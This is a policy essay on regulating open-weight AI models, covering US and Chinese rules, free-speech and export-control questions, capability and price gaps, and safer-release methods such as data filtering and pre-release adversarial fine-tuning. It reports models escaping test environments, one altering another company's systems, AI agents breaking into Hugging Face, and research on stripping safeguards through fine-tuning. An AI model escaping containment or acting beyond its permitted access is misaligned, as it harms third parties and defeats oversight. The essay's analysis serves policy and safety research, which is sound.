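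Anthropic and the signatories also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. A recent incident supports the letter. After the OpenAI agents described earlier broke into Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but these blocked the work, so they used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines. Anthropic's counterexample comes from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Both could be right, because programmers can often fix a software flaw within days. A single rule for open weights would therefore fit either cybersecurity or biology badly.

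### Testing open models too

MacCarthy opposes banning models just because they are Chinese and wants mandatory safety testing for every model, an argument he first made in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). He thinks the industry's campaign was too successful. The Trump administration runs a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Little about the review is public, but it apparently excludes open-weight models.

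This exclusion would have a strange result at Meta. During a cybersecurity test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Doing so would exempt the newer model from the review, even though publishing the weights makes any fault harder to correct. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it did not intrude on anyone else's site.

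Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless if users can strip out its safeguards within minutes. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy responds that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This understates the difference, because the company behind a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the account. A better answer to the critics is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do, which is what matters most for a model that anyone can alter.

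MacCarthy accepts that such tests would achieve little unless the government banned models that failed. His plan therefore needs the ban on hosting and use, with its enforcement problems, but only for models that testers have found dangerous. Users would lose much less than under a ban based on a model's country of origin.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment could rule out some of these measures. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government order that blocks publication in advance. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

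Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that weights differ from source code because people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights mainly function as instructions for a machine (Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes the opposite view. It argues that developers make language models out of human expression, so the models have a claim to be "pure speech". Any restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling reason and restrict no more than necessary. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes a position between the two. It argues that ChatGPT's output is not ordinary speech, because if ChatGPT says that Paul is the best Beatle,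 no person at OpenAI is expressing that opinion to anyone. But the essay does not deny that laws about weights could sometimes violate the First Amendment.

The government could face legal trouble even if weights are not speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Their view is somewhat more credible because they want legal ways to constrain dangerous AI, and Scher worked on MIRI's draft agreement. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections from the start, whatever courts later decide. Film censorship offers a model. In 1965 the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to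 block a film.

A ban on publishing model weights directly raises a First Amendment problem, and so does a test that developers must pass before they publish. A procurement ban hardly raises one, because the government may choose what software it buys. A Chinese laboratory that publishes from Beijing has no First Amendment rights to assert, but an American site or researcher sharing the same weights might.

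### What export law can still reach

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. The rule excluded any model whose weights were public, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and the Trump administration began to rescind it that May. Even if open weights are the greater danger, export licences are poorly suited to controlling them, because a licence requires permission to send something abroad and people abroad can already download public weights.

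The Commerce Department tried another approach on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department worried that users could get around the models' protections against hacking. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards (Cody 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

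According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. The day after the order, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as access without borders. The controls left Anthropic's customers, including Americans, without access for almost three weeks and gave them a reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off.

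Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest is chips, which a laboratory needs to train its next model and users need to run the present one. Another is access to closed American models, since distillers have to open accounts and send millions of requests. Controls on the published weights themselves would work badly. According to an article in Just Security, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access for Americans as well and do little about foreign risks.

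### Beijing has not decided either

Only China's government could directly stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing weights. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source. Many observers took this as a commitment to open weights. Graham Webster, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Xi went on to speak of the need for security and control, and ended by calling for better measures against losing control of AI. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

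So far openness has served China well. It has put Chinese technology into products around the world and helped start-ups attract investors and staff. It also suits companies that have too few chips to serve many customers while they train their next models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change China's approach, because the state already monitors the platforms anyone would need to reach a large audience, but he thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might change it. He wrote that in August, a month before the report on Zhipu's hacking abilities.

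China shows signs of tightening access to its open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology that would include them. The House committees add that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If China stopped its companies from publishing weights, Americans would keep the models they had already downloaded but get no new ones. American companies that rely on Chinese weights therefore risk losing access to new models even if Washington imposes no ban. A US ban on use would also stop them from using the models they already have.

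### What was in force by December 2026

The binding American measures were much narrower than the debate in July. A December 2025 law had restricted DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying, and to remove, DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on its models. The order is dated 24 July, but the government published it only on 20 October. Bot Mutiny reports that agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days for a compelling reason. The order does not bind private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

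Most of the risks DHS cited come from DeepSeek's hosted service, which collects personal data and sends users' requests to servers in China. An agency that ran the weights on its own computers would avoid those risks. Only the department's warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" applies to downloaded copies, but the order covers those copies too.

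On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment firms linked to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets (Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026)). The case had nothing to do with open weights or distillation. In July, Uren had thought it almost certain that Chinese AI companies would go on the Entity List. By mid-October the government had listed none of them over distillation and had no general policy on it, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile introduced its own defences, such as preventing users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning.

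Congress was still gathering evidence for its case. The House committees' report of 20 November compares Chinese models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. It also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. NTIA had wanted to collect this kind of evidence, but by its standard the break-ins count against open weights only if the attacker could not have done as well with other tools.

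The committees group their recommendations under five headings: build an American alternative, find out which models are running where, share information about threats, punish illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. None of the headings calls for a ban, and the measures already in force did not stop any American company from publishing its own weights or running Kimi K3.

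## What open weights provide and what a restriction would remove

The loss from a broader restriction would depend on what people could use instead. Some could switch to a hosted service and others to a foreign open-weight model. These alternatives differ in ability and price, and for some purposes a hosted service cannot replace an open-weight model.

### How far open models trail

The most detailed estimate of the gap between open and closed models is for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

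To measure the lag, AISI takes a new open model, finds the earlier closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between the two releases. One test set has 70 separate hacking tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others suited to someone with ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months.

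AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated networks have no defenders watching them. It also made no special effort to get the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The biggest uncertainty was whether open models could match the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October a newer Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, had matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

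The gap in general ability is similar. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. That gap equaled 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

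A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 (yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*). R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which argues against fear of open models, puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models. That may be true on some test, but it doesn't represent the overall gap well.

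### Price and performance

Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65% of coding tasks from the company's own businesses at the first attempt, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon had kept these tasks out of Ergo's training. Ergo's cost on the tasks was a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

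Amazon gives Ergo's average cost as $1.41 per task, so Opus would cost about $14. Each solved task would cost about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus. A company that can check answers automatically could try Ergo first and pass only the failures to Opus. It would pay about $6.30 per task on average, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything, and solve at least as many tasks as Opus would alone.

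The saving depends on the type of work. Ergo beats Opus 74% to 71% on DeepSWE, a public coding test. But it solved 20.5% of Amazon's longest tasks, compared with 60.1% for Opus, so a customer with long projects would still need the closed model for most of them.

AISI found large price differences between models of similar ability. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents on tasks that cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5. Attackers benefit too, since they can afford many more attempts.

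Open models are cheap largely because anyone may host them. In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 and competed on price, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5 (Nagle and Yue 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*). If US law forbade publishing weights, Amazon could still sell Ergo through its own cloud, where it costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (Aleinikov 2026, *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5*). But no other company could sell the same model for less.

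### What users could save by switching

Nagle and Yue estimate that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving to open models. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of different models. For every closed model and every week of that summer, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and also scored higher on a benchmark. If they found one, they moved all the closed model's work to it. In the middle one of their three estimates, spending fell by 70.6%. They then applied this percentage to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion:

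0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

Both numbers are rough. OpenRouter handles at most about 1% of the market, and its customers are unusually willing to try different models. The market figure comes from extrapolating a survey of 150 companies, and other methods give savings from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The calculation also assumes that customers care only about price and benchmark scores. But they kept paying for closed models, which then handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue suggest several possible reasons. Some are good, such as the cost of rebuilding software around a new model or the wish for an established supplier that can be held liable. Others are mistaken, such as the belief that using an open model exposes a company's data to its competitors. The more customers who had good reasons, the smaller the real savings would be.

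The $24.8 billion is money that users did not save, so a ban could not have taken it from them in 2025. A less prominent calculation in the paper comes closer to the cost of a ban. If open models had not existed and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality, those users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more. That is only 1.0% to 3.5% of the market, because relatively few people used open models and many of those who did could have switched to cheap closed ones such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

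The loss would probably be much larger today. Open-weight models now handle 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter for which the model is known (Tunguz, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 in early 2025. For their lower figure, Nagle and Yue also assume that closed models would cost the same without open competitors, and they leave out models that people fine-tune or run on their own machines.

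### Uses that need the weights

Most people who ask a model to draft an email or fix a program do not care where the weights are. A restriction would cost them some money at most. Other uses are harder to replace:

| Use | Closest hosted substitute | What users would still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, coding, customer service | Any hosted model of similar quality | Lower prices |
| Work on confidential data | A contract that limits what the host may do with the data | Certainty that the data never leave the building |
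| Use without an internet connection | None | The whole use |
| Deep customisation | The host's own fine-tuning service | Changes the host does not offer, such as merging two models |
| Research into a model's internals | Access by agreement with the developer | The freedom to study a model without its maker's permission |
| A model that stays the same for years | A promise to keep an old version running | Protection if the host breaks the promise or closes |
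| Independence from a foreign supplier | A domestic hosted model, if there is one | Control, in countries without a strong developer |

Open weights are most clearly useful for research. To study what happens inside a model when it gives a false answer, a researcher has to read its internal numbers while it runs, but a hosted service normally returns only the answer. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) lists other work that closed services do not allow, including combining models and developing ways to run them more efficiently. AISI says that some of its safety research needs model weights. A restriction meant to make AI safer would therefore hinder some safety research.

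Not all of these users need the newest model. A hospital that sorts referral letters with a model on its own computers could keep using that model for years after a ban on new releases. The ban would affect a safety researcher sooner, because findings about an old model may not hold for a much stronger one.

Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run, so those who work offline mostly use much smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year. A limit on only the most capable open models would not affect these users at first, but it would once small models became equally capable.

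### Independence from a foreign supplier

In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, which reminded governments and companies outside the United States of this risk. At a panel that month, Saif Khan said he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models as a result, at least in marginal cases (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). According to Lawfare, the Japanese AI company Sakana advertised its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

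But the availability of Chinese weights depends on decisions in Beijing. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover deploying models abroad if they contain those technologies. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. Earlier that year, Chinese officials had discussed options that went as far as barring public release of the most advanced models.

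The draft is milder than that. It would exempt technology that developers have already published and simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation ended on 15 November, and the final rules could differ. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, had already described a tiered system emerging in August, under which developers would publish basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

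The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The best Chinese models could therefore be available to foreign customers only as hosted services, which a government can switch off.

### If foreign weights appear anyway

A common objection to restricting American developers is that one more American release adds almost no risk. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever the US government does, and that closed models can give much of the same help. It adds that the main obstacles to making biological and chemical weapons are laboratory skills, materials and equipment, rather than a lack of written information.

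The argument's strength depends on who would publish first. Suppose an American company could publish a model today and a foreign company will publish an equally capable one in *d* months. A ban that binds only the American company delays public access to that capability by *d* months. If the foreign model is already out, *d* is zero and the ban causes no delay.

*d* is close to zero for the open models that American companies publish now. In Amazon's own comparison, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of nine public benchmarks, although Ergo led on Amazon's private tests. Withholding Ergo's weights would have deprived attackers of very little, but it would have denied American users the best domestic model they could run themselves.

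A ban would have a different effect if a leading American company decided to publish its best closed model. Foreign open models are four to seven months behind the best closed American models in hacking, so a ban would preserve a lead of about that long. Today's users would lose nothing, because the companies already keep these models closed. A narrow rule for models well ahead of anything already public would therefore protect against a company changing its mind, without affecting models like Ergo.

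The Wilson Center's argument also has a weakness when governments apply it to one release after another. Each model may add little to the one before, so no single release looks dangerous enough to stop. After ten releases, the public could have a capability that nobody would have agreed to publish in one step. Comparing a new model with what was available a year or two earlier would reveal the accumulated increase, but it would not recall the models already released.

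If Beijing keeps its strongest models at home, *d* could grow from months to years. An American ban would then hold back dangerous capabilities for much longer, but users would also lose much more because they would have no comparable foreign model to use.

### When a few months are worth having

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Whether more time is useful depends on how long the preparation takes.

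Let *P* be the number of months defenders need after a dangerous ability first appears in closed models, *L* the usual lag before open models have it, and *d* an extra delay from a restriction. Defenders are then exposed for

*P* − *L* − *d*

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software companies need seven months to repair the flaws a new model can find, and that the lag is five. They are exposed for two months, and a two-month delay closes the gap completely. Any further delay gains them nothing. If a new vaccine takes 36 months to develop and distribute, the same delay cuts the exposure only from 31 months to 29. It may still be worth more than the delay in software, because even a small chance of a pandemic during those two months could outweigh the damage from many cyberattacks.

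A delay is useful only if defenders can work with the closed models. Hugging Face's staff turned to an open-weight model because hosted ones blocked their analysis of the break-in, so a delay without better access could leave defenders worse off. Some weaknesses also recur however long defenders prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 per release. The fixes are public before the update reaches users, so each one gives attackers a new opportunity. The remedy is to get updates to users faster, which would help whether or not a government restricts open weights.

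Delaying every open release by three months would also keep people who depend on open weights three months further behind in capability. On Epoch AI's general index, four months corresponded to 8 points, so they would lose about 6 points, or three quarters of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That could be acceptable for a model that tests show to be dangerous, but it is a large loss for one that is not.

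### Who would bear the loss

A US ban on publishing weights would most harm organisations that need to run a model themselves and cannot use a Chinese one. Federal civilian agencies already have to remove DeepSeek's models. If the government extended that order to other Chinese companies and also banned American open weights, an agency with secret data and no approved hosted service would have only old models. Businesses that can use Kimi K3.1 Pro would lose much less but become more dependent on China.

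A ban on use would hurt American start-ups, hospitals and universities while their competitors abroad kept the same models. University groups have particular reason to worry, because open models let laboratories with little computing power do research they could not otherwise afford. Companies that sell closed models would gain customers. Brookings (2026) warns that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and give other countries the lead in open models.

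Poorer countries have few developers of their own, so they would lose most if the United States and China both restricted the publication of weights. These countries are already vulnerable, because free weights are useless without chips, data centres and services, and a country that gets all of these from one supplier can become just as dependent as if it had rented the model. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telecoms networks in countries such as Ethiopia, which then took years to regain some bargaining power.

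## Designs for releasing weights more safely

People who need to run or alter a model themselves would lose much less than under a ban if developers could keep publishing weights while making only the worst uses harder. Developers have tried to do this by widening access in stages, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and attacking their own models before release to learn what others could make them do. They can also keep the weights private and let outsiders alter the model through a hosted service. Results from 2026 have weakened the case for filtering training data, which had looked like the most durable safeguard.

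### Release in stages

In 2026 the start-up behind the open-weight model Inkling set out how it would publish more dangerous ones. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* makes each decision depend on what the model can do and on how well people outside the company can defend against it. Access widens as follows:

| Stage | Who gets access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Early use through a hosted service | Selected defenders | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the model |
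| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Learn how safeguards fail and what the model could do at worst |
| Monitored public use | Everyone | See how people misuse the model while the company can still stop them |
| Open weights | Everyone | Let people run and alter the model freely |

Anthropic followed the first stage when it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare.

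Thinking Machines would widen access to a model only when the evidence supported it. It could stop at any stage and return to a held-back model once defences improved. But it has not settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt the process or how to measure whether defenders are ready, so two companies could follow the plan faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Thinking Machines has promised a fuller framework with conditions for stopping.

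Inkling skipped most of the stages. Its full weights were on Hugging Face on launch day, and Thinking Machines held back only the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company had judged that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models, so it had little reason to wait. Nobody has yet tried the full sequence on a model that needs it.

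In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) sort models into tiers by how dangerous they are. Most could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, on terms like those of UK Biobank, which shares sensitive health data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving its weights. The most dangerous models would stay closed, even if that left most of the world without them.

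To move a model into a more open tier, a developer would present a safety case, which breaks the claim that a release is safe enough into precise statements and supports each with evidence. One statement might be that the model gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen even after someone has removed its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues propose no numbers for the thresholds, which they want government AI safety institutes to set. The tier with verified downloads is the most fragile because one leaked copy would turn a restricted release into an open one, a problem that a sandbox avoids.

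The Chinese developer Zhipu, whose open model could build complete cyberattacks in September 2026, accepted part of this reasoning in a framework it published two months later with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that warning thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer loses control of an open model after release. Their assessment also considers who might misuse the model and how well society could cope.

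Staging leaves the model's knowledge intact, but it takes time and denies access to people who fail the vetting or never get an invitation. It works for a model of any size, but only while no rival publishes an equally capable one. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek updated its open R1 model the same month, and that the updated model scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Open models are now only months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so a frontier company that spent a year on the stages would gain little from the last few months.

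### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusals because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. A model trained without the dangerous material would first have to learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

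The researchers started with about 24,000 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and had a language model extract a list of technical terms from them. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a second program in the final phase to read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This step took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

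The researchers tested the filtered models on biology questions that serve as a safer stand-in for weapons knowledge. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, they did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects and common-sense reasoning did not fall.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either.

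That attack took 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips. It would cost about $100, assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could afford far more computing. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material, since the test questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also leaves a gap when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so an agent that can search the web could make up for much of what its model never learned. The researchers reply that anyone who can find the text can also read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but a model may still help someone combine and apply many papers.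 Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous topics narrowed the gap, but no defence withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

### What the 2026 experiments found

In the first follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size. The filtered model lost a little ability in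 biology but no measurable ability in other subjects.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and reached a much less hopeful conclusion. The same model can be represented by different sets of weights that give identical answers but respond differently to fine-tuning. Using little compute, the researchers converted the filtered model into a form that learns faster, then fine-tuned it for 293 steps. It scored 69.3% on the material it was learning, compared with 58.5% without the conversion and 68.9% for the unfiltered model.

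They also did the reverse, converting the model trained on unfiltered data into a form that learns more slowly. It then appeared more resistant than the filtered model. They conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one accounts for the form of the weights.

The experiment was small, with three runs of each attack and far fewer steps than the 10,000 in the original study. On questions held back from the fine-tuning, the converted filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 60%, a difference too small to interpret with so few runs. Rosati and colleagues have not shown that a filtered model contains the missing facts, and someone who downloads it and simply asks about them will still get poor answers. But their results cast doubt on how much filtering slows a skilled attacker, which was the main reason to prefer it to other safeguards.

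In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by adding one step, every 50 training steps, that pushed the model away from predicting the medical text they had removed. In a model with about 1 billion weights, filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, while the combination lasted for 2.1 million, or 0.01% of the tokens used in the original training. Every method they tested eventually failed. Adding the extra step also reduced the model's performance in biology by about a third more than filtering alone did.

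Filtering alone lasted about 3,000 times as long in *Deep Ignorance* as in this experiment. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two teams defined failure. Glarou and Jaggi counted filtering as having failed once a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and a model may pick up the language of such papers before it learns many facts. Still, the gap shows that a result from one test, such as 300 million tokens, is a poor guide to how long a safeguard will last in general.

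### Whether filtering would work at the frontier

None of these experiments came close to frontier size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The best evidence from a larger model comes from OpenAI, which roughly halved the text from several biology collections when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. This suggests that a large model can learn a subject from what a partial filter leaves behind, but it does not refute *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it.

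Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific laboratory findings, which a model gets from particular documents and could not easily infer. Hacking is harder to separate, because much of the understanding needed to break into software is also needed to repair it. O'Brien and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as abusive language.

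Developers would have to filter text generated by other models as well as web pages. Axios reports that Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on text from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If those models can produce the information a developer is trying to leave out, their text could bring some of it back.

The loss of useful knowledge would mainly affect people who work on subjects close to the forbidden one. A strict filter removes harmless documents from the training data because they contain words such as "pathogen", and a vaccine laboratory may need that material. The laboratory could reduce the loss by putting the relevant papers in the prompt, but an attacker could get around the filter in the same way.

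### Attacking the model before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it removed the model's safeguards to measure what an attacker could do with it. For that test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is thousands of times the cost of the fine-tuning that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood.

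The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to search the web and solve problems such as finding errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 puzzles, mostly from security competitions.

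The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. In hacking it never beat o3, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

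OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that other open models already did about as well on most of the biology tests. It therefore published the weights, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already public.

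Such a test can miss the true worst case. The team had little training data for some skills, used simple tools and did not try to put back the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison with other open models, however, overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models for harm and they looked less dangerous than they could have been.

The reassuring result applies only to a model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. Zhipu's September 2026 model might well fail the same test.

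The method should work for frontier models, since a company that can train a large model can also fine-tune it. A small developer would find it harder to imitate an attacker with more money and expertise. The test removes no knowledge from the model, but users may lose the open release if the model fails.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open model must include malicious fine-tuning. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported such a test before release.

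Thinking Machines also reports such a test for Inkling. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. However, Thinking Machines describes only training the versions to comply, not the additional practice in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave its model. The test therefore shows what happens when someone removes Inkling's refusals, but not what abilities a well-funded attacker could add. Outsiders have little other information, since the software developer Simon Willison found the model's documentation much shorter than he expects from American laboratories (Willison (2026), in *Inkling*).

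### Changing a model without holding its weights

Through structured access, a developer can let outsiders do more than send a model questions without publishing the model's weights. For example, Thinking Machines' service Tinker lets customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's computers. Customers choose the training examples, the formula that scores the model's errors and the order of the training steps, and Tinker carries out the calculations. The company can monitor and block users.

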